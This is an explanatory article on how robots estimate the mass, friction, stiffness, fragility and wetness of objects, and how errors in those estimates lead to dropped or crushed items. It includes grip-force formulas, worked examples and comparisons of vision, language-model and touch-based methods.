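# How robots estimate the physical properties of objects, and how to keep a wrong estimate from causing harm

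## What a robot needs to know about an object, and why a table of values is not enough

Property estimation is the part of robotics that deals with how heavy, slippery, soft, wet and breakable an object is. Object recognition, the better-known task, gives a robot the object's name and position, such as a mug forty centimetres ahead with its handle to the left. To decide how hard to squeeze, the robot also needs values for the mug's weight and the friction between the glaze and the robot's fingers. If nobody supplies them, the choice of force amounts to a guess at both. The robot's value for any such quantity is a property estimate, whether or not it comes with an uncertainty.

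A wrong estimate can cause harm in ordinary situations. If a robot misjudges how full a plastic bottle is, it can crush an empty one by gripping too hard or drop a full one by gripping too lightly. A wheeled vehicle that mistakes deep water for a puddle can drive into it.

### The properties

| Property | Meaning | Usual unit | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Amount of matter, which sets the weight the robot has to hold | kilogram | The object, contents included |
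| Friction coefficient | Largest sideways force a contact resists, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together | none | The contact between two surfaces |
| Young's modulus | Resistance to stretching or compression, independent of shape | pascal | The material |
| Stiffness | Force needed to deform a particular object by a given distance | newton per millimetre | The object (material and shape together) |
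| Hardness | Resistance to a local dent | Shore scale | The material, chiefly near its surface |
| Fragility | Force or deformation at which damage starts | newton or millimetre | The object, and the way the force reaches it |
| Wetness | Liquid on the surface or soaked into the material | no single unit | A passing state |

Mass is easy to measure. To train a grasping robot, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ViTacPhys*, measured 60 everyday objects, weighing each one five times and averaging the results. Friction took more work to measure. They placed each object on a sloping plane coated with silicone, the material of the robot's fingertips, and found the angle at which it started to slide. The friction coefficient is the tangent of that angle, so an object that starts to slide at 31 degrees has a coefficient of 0.6.

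That number holds only for silicone against that object. Steel on dry steel has a coefficient of roughly 0.75 before it starts to slide, while steel on ice has one of about 0.03, so a friction value for steel has to specify the other surface. For soft objects, a single coefficient is not enough even when both surfaces are known. In *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, Beveridge and Nayar (2026) measured fruit and vegetables and needed a second friction number for each item, because a soft object spreads against the finger and the larger contact area adds some holding force.

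Stiffness depends on an object's shape as well as its material, while Young's modulus does not depend on shape, though people often treat the two as the same. The modulus is stress (force per unit area) divided by strain (relative change in length). A straight rod of modulus *E*, cross-sectional area *A* and length *L*, pressed or pulled along its length, has stiffness *EA/L*, so doubling its length halves its stiffness. An empty drinks can gives way under a thumb even though aluminium has a high modulus.

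A measured value also depends on how it was measured. Liu and colleagues had a person pinch each object between thumb and index finger, plotted force against the closing distance, and took the slope as the stiffness. Because the slope includes the give of the hand and the sensor mounts, they warn that it is not an intrinsic constant of the material. A stiffness measured with one hand or gripper may therefore need correcting before it can be used with another.

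People often use hardness as a proxy for Young's modulus because it is quick to measure. A durometer, a hand-held gauge, presses a small tip into the surface and gives a reading on a Shore scale, such as Shore A for rubbery materials or Shore D for harder plastics. Formulas fitted to experimental data convert the reading into a Young's modulus, but they add their own error.

Fragility is harder to define because the threshold depends on what counts as damage. A glass breaks visibly in a single event, but a bruise on fruit can be hard to see. Beveridge and Nayar used a lighting method that reveals changes below the skin and found signs of damage in an apple that the naked eye would miss. They also found a bruise on a banana photographed a day after it was grasped too firmly. Damage can also build up through repeated careless handling, with no single grasp responsible. Stiffness is a poor guide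 to fragility, since an eggshell is stiff but weak and a rubber ball is soft but very hard to break.

Wetness matters mostly because it changes other properties. Water usually makes a surface more slippery, adds mass to a sponge and weakens a cardboard box. For a vehicle, the relevant quantity is the depth of standing water. Wetness, ripeness, temperature and the level of liquid in a bottle all change over time, so a value measured yesterday may no longer be correct.

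### Looking the values up

The obvious way to get these numbers is to recognise the object and look up its properties in a table. Once someone has compiled the table from handbooks or measurements, the robot needs only a camera to find the right row, and it can do so before touching the object. This works well for steel bolts in a factory bin, because the manufacturer made every bolt to the same drawing.

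Outside the factory, robots often recognise objects using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Because it is trained on large collections of pictures and writing, it can name objects that no engineer listed in advance. It will also answer questions about what a pan's handle is made of or how much the whole pan weighs, but it does so from learned associations between appearance and description, without a scale or force sensor. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore advises treating a VLM's "heavy" or "slippery" as a hypothesis and using further sensing or contact for quantitative and safety-critical judgments.

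*PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the look-up method. It starts from pictures of 8,213 household objects in a product catalogue. A segmentation program divides each picture into parts. For every part, a VLM chooses one of 12 materials and gives a range of Shore hardness, and a further pass over all the views of the object corrects parts with inconsistent labels. The system then looks up density and friction coefficient in a table of engineering values. It calculates Young's modulus from the hardness with a conversion formula and clips the result to the published range for the material. A second network, trained with these values as labels, predicts friction, hardness, modulus and density for every point of a single photograph in 0.13 seconds.

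The network's speed is useful, but it learned friction and density from table entries for a dozen materials, and a friction value listed for one material is incomplete because friction depends on both surfaces in contact. Luo, Bimbo and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robotic Tactile Perception of Object Properties*, a review of touch sensing, that vision alone can recognise a familiar surface material but cannot estimate its physical parameters. Numerical output from a network trained on table values does not refute this, because the network has learned to recognise materials and repeat the values listed for them, which is close to what the review said vision could do.

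The method fails in three ways once the objects are less uniform than bolts.

Objects of the same kind differ in their physical properties. Beveridge and Nayar give the example of a raw and a ripe avocado, which share a name and so would share a row in the table, although the grip that suits the raw one may bruise the ripe one. Finding the right row can also be difficult. Beveridge and Nayar note that reliably telling peaches from nectarines takes elaborate optical measurements that are hard to make in a cluttered, moving scene.

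A robot cannot reliably judge an object's mass by sight when its contents are hidden. A one-litre milk carton weighs about a kilogram when full and a few tens of grams when empty, but can look identical from outside. A catalogue does not help, because the weight it lists for a storage box leaves out whatever the owner has put inside. Liu and colleagues made look-alikes the hardest test of their robot. They used six pairs of objects that looked similar but differed in their measured properties, and none of the objects had appeared in training.

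An object's friction can change even when its material stays the same. A drinking glass wet from the sink slides out of a grip that would hold it dry. Engineering tables list the static friction coefficient of rubber on concrete as about 1.0 when dry and 0.30 when wet. A robot with rubber fingers that used the dry value for a wet block of concrete would squeeze with less than a third of the force it needed. A table can include both values, but the robot still needs a way to detect the water to know which one to use.

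A perfect recogniser would still make all three mistakes. The name of the object, however accurate, does not determine the values.

### From the kind to the particular object

A table is still useful as a starting point if it holds a spread of values for each property instead of a single number. The spread across a kind of object, such as all peaches, is called the class prior. A value for the particular peach in front of the robot is an instance-level estimate. The robot gets the class prior by recognizing what kind of object it is looking at, then narrows it using evidence about the individual object, such as its size in the image, how it yields under a finger, and the force on the wrist during a lift.

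The class prior alone can be enough for many grasps. In simulated grasps of produce, Beveridge and Nayar set the grip force from class averages and succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 95% when touch refined the values during the grasp. The ranges they give for the two figures overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a gain of six percentage points would matter in a packing plant.

Class priors have to come from measurements, which are scarce. The data set behind that experiment covers 270 items in 52 classes, or about five per class, which is little evidence of how much a property varies among avocados. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) reports that existing mass data sets often contain furniture-sized objects and few of the small things a robot would pick up.

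Many estimates made from a photograph are typical values for the object's class, adjusted for size. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) similarly describes mass estimation from images as a mixture of size cues, category knowledge and learned links between appearance and weight. It finds such estimates more reliable in restricted domains than in the open world. Liu and colleagues found that a description based on appearance helps in judging weight but is a poor substitute for contact. They had a VLM describe each object from video frames taken before contact, then trained a predictor to sort unfamiliar objects of familiar kinds into light, medium and heavy. The predictor was right 54% of the time using the description alone, 81% using video and touch during the grasp, and 87.5% using all three.

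### Touch, and the size of the error

Much of the contact evidence in this field comes from visuotactile sensors, which are soft fingertips with a small camera inside that images how the surface deforms when it presses against something. GelSight is the best-known design. As the finger closes, the images show the size of the contact patch and the depth of the indentation, which, combined with a force reading, give evidence about softness. As the arm lifts, the soft surface shears sideways and the object may begin to slip, which gives evidence about mass and friction. The sensor registers only the patch it touches. It is also awkward to fit to a many-fingered hand, and Liu and colleagues used flat pressure arrays instead. Those arrays measure the force pressing into the finger but not the force along its surface, which is one reason their system sorts mass and friction into three classes instead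 of estimating exact values.

No estimate made by eye or touch is exact, so to act safely, a robot needs to know how far off its estimate may be. Suppose it estimates with 90% probability that a carton's mass is between 350 and 450 grams. Its uncertainty is calibrated if, over many objects, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. We can check this by weighing a few hundred objects and counting how many of the true masses fall inside their intervals. If only 60% do, the intervals are too narrow, and so is any safety margin based on them. A single carton is not enough to test calibration, which describes a long run of estimates. Even a calibrated interval can be too wide to be useful. For example, knowing that an object weighs between ten grams and five kilograms would not help a robot choose a grip. The confidence score that a VLM attaches to its answer also needs to be checked.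 Paul and colleagues sensibly discard material labels that fall below a confidence threshold, but we can interpret a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right only after someone has compared such scores with the truth.

Some robots produce no estimate that anyone could check in this way. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It learns largely from recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrators held paper cups gently, the policy may do so too, without producing a number for stiffness or breaking force. Liu and colleagues observe that recent vision-based action models rarely use explicit physical properties. This saves the work of measuring those properties, but it means a tester can inspect only the movement and its result.

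A team that wants explicit estimates naturally starts with the task and works out how wrong a mass or friction coefficient can be before the object slips or breaks, since that determines which sensors are worth buying. Next come images, which are easy to collect and require no contact, and then touching, pushing and lifting. Breaking force and wetness need separate methods, because breaking force can't be measured directly without damaging the object and wetness can change between grasps. The team then has to attach an uncertainty to each estimate, check that uncertainty against measured objects, and decide what the robot does when it is large, such as gripping more gently, making a small exploratory touch (probing) or leaving the object alone. Before testing the whole system on new objects, which is the last step, the team needs to set limits on force and speed that apply whatever the estimate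 is. These limits can also constrain a policy that makes no estimates.

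## How an error in a property becomes a wrong force

A gripper with two opposing fingers squeezes an object, and friction holds it up. A short formula gives the force this grip needs, and an engineer can use it to work out how large an error in the estimated mass or friction is tolerable.

### The least force that holds an object

Suppose each finger presses with a force *F*. Friction at one finger can resist a sideways force of up to μ*F*, where μ is the friction coefficient, so two fingers can hold up 2μ*F*. The object stays in the grip if this is at least its weight, *mg*, where *m* is the mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The least force per finger is therefore

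*F* = *mg* / (2μ)

Paul and colleagues use this formula to turn their network's estimates into a grip force for each visible point of an object.

Lifting takes more force than holding. To accelerate the object upwards at a rate *a*, friction has to supply *m*(*g* + *a*), and the least force per finger becomes

*F* = *m*(*g* + *a*) / (2μ)

The same formula applies when an arm brakes at the end of a downward movement, because slowing a descent is an upward acceleration. A grip firm enough for a stationary arm can fail when the arm stops suddenly.

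Some papers give the total force for both fingers. *DeliGrasp* (2024), which describes a system that uses a language model to estimate an object's mass and friction, therefore gives the force as *m*(*g* + *a*)/μ. An engineer who copied that value into a controller that sets the force per finger would double the grip force.

### The safe force range

Too much force can also damage the object, so the safe force range lies between the force at which the object slips and the force at which it is damaged. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) measured both ends of this range for a variety of objects. The robot lifted each object, relaxed its grip until the object began to slip, then tightened it until the object resisted less than expected, a sign that it was giving way. The range was 0.5 to 1.3 N for a block of tofu, 0.8 to 1.9 N for a blueberry and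 0.8 to 2.6 N for a business card held by its edges.

The upper limit for an egg depends heavily on how damage is defined. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, calculated that an egg typically starts to crack at about 5 N per finger, although in the published tests they used for comparison, breaking a shell took about 49 N. They chose the lower figure, which marks the first crack on the inside of the shell, because US grading standards downgrade an egg with even a hairline crack. A robot carrying eggs to a frying pan could accept a higher limit. The 5 N figure comes from a computer model, and nobody has yet checked the damage predictions with a physical robot.

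A robot can complete its task while applying a force outside the safe range. Park and colleagues ran ten publicly available VLA policies in simulation on six of the more delicate objects. The policies completed 48.3% of attempts, but only 13.5% of attempts were both complete and free of damage.

Sometimes the gripper's lowest force is too high for the object. In *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects*, Pavlic, Geier and colleagues (2026) used an industrial gripper that visibly damaged paper cups and plastic bottles even at its lowest force setting, 15 N. A better estimate would not have helped until they added fingertip force sensors and a controller that used them.

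### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a robot is about to pick up a thin cup whose wall buckles at about 6 N per finger. The robot estimates a mass of 0.20 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.5. The table gives the force needed to hold the cup if these estimates are right, and if they are wrong in two common ways.

| True state of the cup | Mass | Friction | Least force per finger | Safe range |
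|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.20 kg | 0.5 | 1.96 N | 1.96 to 6 N |
| Wet, which halves the friction | 0.20 kg | 0.25 | 3.92 N | 3.92 to 6 N |
| Heavier than estimated by a factor of 1.78 | 0.356 kg | 0.5 | about 3.5 N | 3.5 to 6 N |
| Wet and heavier | 0.356 kg | 0.25 | about 7 N | none |

The factor of 1.78 is realistic for a mass judged by eye, since it matches the average error of the network that Paul and colleagues trained.

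If the robot adds a 50% margin to its calculated minimum, it grips with 2.9 N and drops the cup in all three of the other cases. A 100% margin gives 3.92 N, which holds the heavier cup and is only just enough for the wet one. A cup that is both wet and heavier needs 7 N, but its wall buckles at 6 N, so this grip would be unsafe even with a perfect estimate. With that estimate, though, the robot could predict the failure and either support the cup from below or leave it where it is.

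The formula also assumes that the fingers grip the cup in line with its centre of gravity. For an off-centre grip, *mg*/(2μ) is a minimum, and the robot may need much more force. *Semi-Peaucellier Linkage and Differential Mechanism for Linear Pinching and Self-Adaptive Grasping* (2025) shows that the force then depends on the distance to the centre of gravity and the angle of the object, as well as on weight and friction. If the fingers touch the dry 0.20 kg cup over patches 5 mm in radius, with even pressure, and the centre of gravity lies 1 cm to one side, it takes about 5.9 N per finger just to stop the cup tilting. With soft fingertips, according to *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025), the friction coefficient times the normal force no longer gives the largest sideways load an off-centre grip can take. The controller in *Perception,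 Control and Hardware for In-Hand Slip-Aware Object Manipulation with Parallel Grippers* (2024) therefore calculates a force for the twist as well as the sideways load, and adds an adjustable safety margin.

### Why errors in mass and friction multiply

The least force is proportional to mass and inversely proportional to friction, so the ratio of the force needed to the force calculated is

(true mass / estimated mass) × (estimated friction / true friction)

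For the wet, heavier cup this is 1.78 × 2 = 3.56, and 3.56 times 1.96 N is about 7 N.

Researchers often give errors in mass and friction as log errors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A log error is the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the estimate and the true value. A factor of 1.78 is a log error of 0.58 and a factor of 2 is a log error of 0.69, for a total of 1.27. The safe range for the cup as estimated runs from 1.96 to 6 N, a factor of 3.06, which has a logarithm of 1.12, so the two errors add up to more than the width of the range.

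An engineer can use this to set the required accuracy. Suppose the true safe range for a cup is 1.96 to 6 N, a ratio of 3.06, and the robot multiplies its calculated minimum by 1.75, the square root of that ratio. The resulting force is safe if the calculated minimum is within a factor of 1.75 of the true one. The engineer can divide this allowance between the two properties, for example a factor of 1.4 for mass and 1.25 for friction, since 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75. A mass error of a factor of 1.78 would slightly exceed the whole allowance by itself. For Han's tofu, the same calculation gives a total allowance of only 1.6. The allowance must also cover upward acceleration, an off-centre grip and errors in the gripper's own force.

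Errors do not always add up in this way. If a robot overestimates both mass and friction by half, the errors cancel and the grip force is correct. A tester who checks only whether the object was dropped will miss both errors, and the robot may start dropping things after someone improves the mass estimate alone. If the errors are independent, their typical sizes combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so spreads of 0.3 and 0.4 in the logarithms give 0.5 instead of 0.7. But the errors may not be independent. A full can straight from the fridge is heavier than an empty one and also wet with condensation, so a robot that assumes the can is empty and dry will grip too lightly for both reasons.

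The required force is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, so the same absolute error matters more on slippery objects. If the robot uses 0.5 where the true coefficient is 0.4, the object needs 25% more force than calculated. If it uses 0.2 where the true value is 0.1, the object needs twice as much. An average absolute friction error can therefore make a system look safer than it is on wet glass.

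### Stiffness and grippers that control position

Although stiffness is not in the formula, it affects the force when a gripper controls the position of its fingers instead of the force, as many grippers do. If the commanded opening is narrower than the object, the fingers compress the object by the difference, and the force on it is roughly its stiffness multiplied by that distance. A gripper that closes 2 mm too far applies 2 N to an object with a stiffness of 1 N/mm and 20 N to one with a stiffness of 10 N/mm. For the cup in the example, 2 N would be just enough to hold it and 20 N would crush it. The extra 2 mm could come from a wrong stiffness estimate or from an error in the camera's measurement of the object's width.

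Grip force is also difficult to adjust finely on stiff objects. The gripper that Pavlic and colleagues used accepts only whole-number positions from 0 to 255, so the force changed in steps, which were larger for stiffer objects. If one position step were 0.3 mm, it would change the force by 0.3 N at a stiffness of 1 N/mm and by 3 N at 10 N/mm. Steps of 3 N would leave only one or two usable settings between 1.96 and 6 N.

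Soft finger pads reduce the problem, because the pads and the object compress together like springs placed end to end. If the pads have a combined stiffness of 5 N/mm, closing 2 mm too far produces about 1.7 N on the softer object and 6.7 N on the stiffer one, compared with 2 N and 20 N with rigid fingers.

Fingertip force sensors make a robot much less dependent on its stiffness estimate, but the estimate can still matter if the software uses it to set a force limit. Han's controller used stiffness to set a provisional upper limit for each object. Han had assumed that no object would be softer than 0.2 N/mm, so the software raised any lower reading to that value. It therefore raised the tofu's reading from 0.02 to 0.2 N/mm and set a provisional limit of 2 N. The tofu collapsed in trials that relied on this limit. Increasing the force slowly while monitoring the tofu's response lowered the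 limit to 1.3 N.

### What each error leads to

| Property | Error in the estimate | What the robot does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Too low | Grips too lightly | A heavy pan falls on someone's foot |
| Mass | Too high | Grips too hard, or lifts with too much effort | A cup collapses and spills hot coffee on a hand; the arm jerks up towards a person |
| Friction | Too high | Grips too lightly | A knife slides out of the fingers and falls |
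| Friction | Too low | Grips too hard | Fruit bruises; an open bottle squirts out cleaning fluid |
| Stiffness | Too low | Closes its fingers too far | A drinking glass cracks and leaves sharp edges |
| Stiffness | Too high | Stops closing too early, or sets the force limit too high | A jar slips; soft food collapses |
| Breaking force | Too high | Allows more force than the object can take | A light bulb shatters and cuts someone |
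| Breaking force | Too low | Limits its grip to less than the object needs | A full glass jar falls and breaks |
| Wetness | Missed | Uses the friction of a dry surface, or drives into water | A wet glass falls; deep water traps the people in a vehicle |
| Wetness | Reported on a dry surface | Grips too hard, or brakes for no reason | A cup buckles; a following car hits the vehicle |

Young's modulus and hardness have no rows of their own because errors in them usually reach the gripper through stiffness or breaking force.

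### Why a gentler grip can be more dangerous

When a robot's estimate is uncertain, whether it should grip lightly depends on the harm that crushing or dropping the object would do. A light grip is usually right for an empty paper cup, because dropping one does little harm. A kitchen knife calls for a firm grip, because the handle can take far more force than most grippers apply, and a light grip could let the blade fall on someone. A thin cup of hot coffee is dangerous either way, since crushing it and dropping it both spill the coffee.

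A light grip also leaves less margin for sudden movements. If a robot holds the dry 0.20 kg cup with 2.2 N per finger, an upward acceleration of 1.2 m/s² is enough to make the cup slip. At 4 N per finger, it takes about 10 m/s², and the force is still well below the 6 N that would buckle the wall. Once an object starts to slide, friction usually drops, so a grip that was almost strong enough may not stop the fall. A controller that detects slipping can grip harder. Pavlic and colleagues' controller did this when a steel mug full of water began to slip, and the mug did not fall.

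Results from Park and colleagues suggest the same trade-off. They retrained one VLA policy on examples in which grip strength suited the object. The share of attempts it completed fell from 70.8% to 38.9%, but the share of completed attempts without damage rose from 19.6% to 64.3%. The retraining also differed from the original training in other ways, so the new examples may not explain the whole change. Their benchmark does not model damage from drops, so a failed attempt would get the same score whether it left an egg safely on the table or dropped it on the floor.

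### How an error passes through the software unnoticed

Robot software often works in stages. A perception program estimates the object's properties, a planner chooses the movement, another program chooses where to grip, and a controller sets the force. If the perception program passes on only a single number, the later stages get no information about how reliable it is. For example, they would receive the same mass of 0.20 kg whether it was measured on a scale or guessed.

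Suppose the evidence about the cup is consistent with any mass from 0.11 to 0.36 kg, and the perception program passes on 0.20 kg. The planner treats the cup as light and chooses a fast route over a laptop. The grip program chooses a pinch from the side, because the calculated force of 1.96 N is far below the 6 N limit. The controller adds 20% and holds the force at about 2.4 N. If the cup actually weighs 0.36 kg, it slips out, even though every program has worked as designed. The measured force in the log will match the commanded force, so an engineer will not find the fault in the controller. A controller with slip detection might save the cup by gripping harder, but by then it is too late to choose a slower route or a grip from below.

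Published systems also work with single numbers. Paul and colleagues, who leave testing on a robot to future work, present grip-force maps that show more than 250 N for the slick legs of some furniture, but not how wrong that figure might be. *DeliGrasp* treats the force calculated from a language model's guesses as at least the true minimum, but this holds only if any error in the guesses makes the object seem heavier or more slippery than it is.

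Errors can also build up inside the perception program. When Paul and colleagues calculated mass by multiplying estimated density by estimated volume, the average log error was 0.90, compared with 0.57 when their network predicted mass directly.

Han's controller uses the uncertainty to narrow the safe force range from both ends. In one demonstration, Han struck an aluminium block with a rod while the gripper held the block near the lower force limit. With the uncertainty included, the limit rose, the gripper tightened and the block stayed in place, whereas with a fixed limit the block fell. The demonstration used only one object, and Han also reports a trial in which the robot handled tofu successfully without the uncertainty.

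The tofu shows how much a controller can miss if it receives only the two limits. The tofu's safe range is 0.5 to 1.3 N, but Han's force readings could be off by nearly 0.5 N even during steady contact. Allowing for an error of 0.5 N raises the lower limit to 1.0 N and reduces the upper limit to 0.8 N, so no force is certain to be safe.

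## Estimating properties from images

A camera lets a robot estimate an object's properties before touching it, and many robots have no other sensor that can do this. Researchers have mostly tested these estimates on mass, because catalogues list weights and a scale can check them. They have far fewer measurements of friction. Paul and colleagues note that no benchmark provides measured values for Young's modulus or density.

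Software can estimate an object's physical properties from an image by rebuilding the object in 3D and looking up values for its materials, by prompting a vision-language model (VLM) for the values, or by running a neural network that outputs them in a single pass.

### Rebuilding the object and naming its materials

*Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeRF2Physics, which most later systems use as a baseline. It estimates an object's mass from about 30 photographs, as follows.

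1. A neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the 3D shape of a single scene from photographs, gives the distance to the surface along 100,000 lines of sight. The software turns these distances into a cloud of surface points.
2. For each point, the software cuts a small patch out of every photograph that shows it. A network called CLIP converts the patches into lists of numbers. CLIP does the same for phrases, so the software can measure how well a patch matches the words "oak wood".
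3. A captioning model describes one photograph in a sentence. GPT-3.5 reads the sentence, without seeing the picture, and lists five materials the object might contain, with a range of densities and a thickness for each.
4. The software gives each point a weighted average of the five densities, with more weight on the materials that match the patch best.
5. It multiplies density by thickness and area, adds up the results over the surface, and scales the total by a constant chosen on other objects.

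The average in step 4 is

estimate = Σ *y*ₖ exp(*w*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*w*ₖ/*T*)

where *y*ₖ is the density listed for material *k*, *w*ₖ is its match with the patch, and a small *T* lets the best match dominate. Averaging worked better than choosing the best match outright, with a log error of 0.61 instead of 0.78 on the objects used for tuning. It can also produce a density that no candidate material has. If a black surface matches steel (about 7,850 kg/m³) and plastic (about 1,000 kg/m³) equally well, the estimate is about 4,400 kg/m³, which is badly wrong in either case.

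Zhai and colleagues show a failure of this sort, in which the software mistook the body of a black plastic cart for steel because the two materials look identical under black paint. In another failure, the captioning model called a wooden box a brick, so GPT-3.5 proposed sand and concrete as possible materials, but not wood.

Zhai and colleagues report an average log error of 0.771 for mass, or a factor of about 2.2, on 100 test products from an Amazon catalogue. Later papers usually quote 0.736, the figure given in *VoMP* (Dagli, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). *VoMP* also reports timing the method at about 24 minutes per object.

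Most successors keep the look-up and speed up the reconstruction. PUGS represents the object as a cloud of soft blobs, called Gaussians, instead of a NeRF, but still takes about 18 minutes. *PhysGS* (2025) also uses Gaussians and adds an uncertainty to each estimate. According to Paul and colleagues, AURA gets the shape from one pass of a pretrained network, then uses CLIP, a VLM and a material database, all in 4.7 seconds. *PhysGraph* (2026) points out that NeRF2Physics and PUGS are also hard to use in a cluttered kitchen because they handle individual objects and need offline training.

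### Asking a model for the number

A robot can skip the reconstruction and use a language model to estimate the object's weight. In *DeliGrasp*, an early example, GPT-4 received a short phrase such as "paper cup filled with water", with no picture, and returned a mass, a friction coefficient and a spring constant (a stiffness). The system calculated a minimum force from these values and wrote a program that closed the gripper in small steps until the measured contact force reached that minimum. The spring constant set how quickly the force rose.

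The robot attempted ten grasps on each of 12 delicate objects, from a paper aeroplane to a bag of rice. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best conventional controller and 28% for a gripper that closed with full force. These grasps relied on poor estimates from GPT-4. Its mass estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average, and nine of the 12 were too high. Its spring constant estimates were wrong by a factor of 6.5.

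The gripper succeeded partly because it measured the contact force itself. GPT-4 estimated friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8, while the experimenters assumed 0.33 for every object without measuring it. If 0.33 was about right, GPT-4's high friction values lowered the calculated force while its high masses raised it, so the errors offset each other. The success rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 estimated the properties accurately.

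The method also relied on a person to supply the right words. When the robot had to lift an unusually large avocado of about 306 g, GPT-4 Turbo estimated 200 g, as GPT-4 had for an ordinary one, and the robot succeeded in two of ten attempts. The team also fine-tuned a smaller model on PhysObjects, a set of comparisons between household objects, and prompted it to compare the avocado with a typical one. This model estimated 300 g and the robot succeeded every time, but someone still had to tell the model that the avocado was large.

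Newer systems show the model a picture as well. *CoRAL* (2026), for instance, gives GPT-4o an image of the scene along with each object's name and position, has it estimate each object's mass and friction coefficient, and uses the estimates in the robot's internal simulation.

VLMs have improved a great deal at judging mass. In 2024, Zhai and colleagues found that the VLM LLaVA tended to give round answers such as 1 kg or 10 kg. Its average log error was 1.89, which corresponds to being off by a factor of 6.6. *PhysQuantAgent* tested newer models on about 300 everyday objects whose median mass was 80 grams, compared with 12.7 kg in the Amazon catalogue. It scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778, and both beat NeRF2Physics on the same objects.

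Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 0.806 with a box drawn around the object, to 0.789 with the object's width and height marked in real units, and to 0.796 with an image generator's drawing of the object cut open. These drawings contain no evidence about the object's actual interior, because the generator produced them from the outside view. Some showed parts that did not exist, which led the model to overestimate the mass.

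Grip force is harder to estimate because it also depends on friction. *Exp-Force* (2026) reports an average error in predicted force of 1.86 N for GPT-5.2 and 1.52 N for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both errors are larger than the 1.1 N width of the safe range that Han measured for a blueberry (0.8 to 1.9 N). The models usually recognised the object but then made up a friction coefficient, such as 0.6, and put it into the standard formula for rigid objects. When the prompt included suitable examples from earlier grasps, the errors fell to 0.56 N and 0.43 N. A small collection of measured grasps may therefore help an engineer who wants to use a VLM more than a newer model would.

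### Training one network to output the values

A network that outputs the values directly needs very many labelled examples. Nobody has measured stiffness or friction at every point of thousands of objects, so a vision-language model (VLM) produces the labels.

Dagli and colleagues' network, VoMP, predicts Young's modulus, density and Poisson's ratio (how much a material narrows when stretched) throughout an object's volume. It divides a 3D model of the object into small cubes and, for each cube, averages the image features visible from many directions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, converts each cube's features into a two-number code, and a decoder turns the code into the three properties. The team trained the decoder on 100,562 combinations of values from material databases, so the output stays close to real materials. VoMP takes 3.6 seconds to process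 an object.

To make the training labels, Dagli and colleagues used 1,624 3D models with 8,089 parts. For each part, they gave a VLM a view of the whole object, a close view of the surface, the material's name and the published property ranges for three similar materials. The VLM then output the part's property values.

On 166 held-out objects, VoMP's average density error was 9%, compared with 104% for NeRF2Physics. However, the same procedure had produced the labels for those objects, so the result measures how well VoMP reproduces the VLM's choices. VoMP was less accurate when tested against real weights. When the team multiplied predicted density by known volume for the 100 catalogue products, the average log error in mass was 0.631, a factor of 1.9. If the densities had been within about 9% of the truth and the volumes correct, the masses would also have been within about 9%. Hollow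 products may account for some of the gap, and Dagli and colleagues call mass an imperfect proxy for density. *Adaptive Volumetric Mechanical Property Fields Invariant to Resolution* (2026) reports a density error of 22% for VoMP in its comparisons.

PhysVGGT, published in September 2026, needs only one photograph and also predicts friction. To create its friction and density labels, a VLM chose each part's material from a list of 12, and a table supplied the values for that material. Paul and colleagues labelled about 123,000 catalogue images this way, with 15 views of each object. For every part, they gave the VLM images of the full object, the object with the part highlighted, and a close-up. When a part's material differed between views, they used a majority vote over the VLM's corrections. The mass labels were the actual catalogue weights, which were available for 7,326 objects.

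The network has a large part that the team left unchanged and a small part that they trained. The large part, StreamVGGT, has 1.26 billion parameters and had already learned to recover 3D shape from images. Two branches use its output:

- The map branch produces friction, hardness, Young's modulus and density for every pixel. A coupling module lets the features for each property influence the others at the same spot, and all four share one decoder.
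- The mass branch averages the features over the whole image and predicts the logarithm of the mass.

The trained parts have about 32 million parameters in total. When the team also retrained part of the large network, every result got worse, probably because the network began to fit errors in the labels.

The table compares the results for mass on the same 100 catalogue products.

| Method | Average log error | Equivalent factor | Time per object |
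|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF2Physics | 0.736 | 2.1 | 1,455 s |
| PUGS | 0.661 | 1.9 | 1,058 s |
| VoMP | 0.631 | 1.9 | 3.6 s |
| AURA | 0.582 | 1.8 | 4.7 s |
| PhysVGGT | 0.574 | 1.8 | 0.13 s |

With only 100 objects, the difference between AURA and PhysVGGT is too small to rank them, although PhysVGGT's average error was much lower, at 4.7 kg compared with 8.3 kg for AURA. PhysVGGT also had the advantage of training on other products from the same catalogue. It kept most of its accuracy on a separate set of real household photographs, with a log error of 0.585. The median human guess on those photographs had an error of 0.459, and combining several people's guesses reduced it to 0.323.

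The factor of 1.8 is an average, and the error will be larger for many objects. If the log errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an average of 0.574 implies that one estimate in ten is wrong by more than a factor of 3.3. The thin cup in the worked example could tolerate a total error of a factor of 1.75. Under the same assumption, about 44% of mass estimates would exceed that limit even with no error in friction.

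PhysVGGT's average error for friction was 0.102, about half the 0.209 to 0.222 of the earlier methods in the same table, but the evidence is thin. The data set has 13 real scenes, and Zhai and colleagues measured friction at only six points, on six objects. They measured sliding friction against fabric rather than a rubber fingertip. They also reported an error of 0.155 for NeRF2Physics, whereas Paul and colleagues got 0.217 when they reran it. PhysVGGT's error is about a third lower than the original figure.

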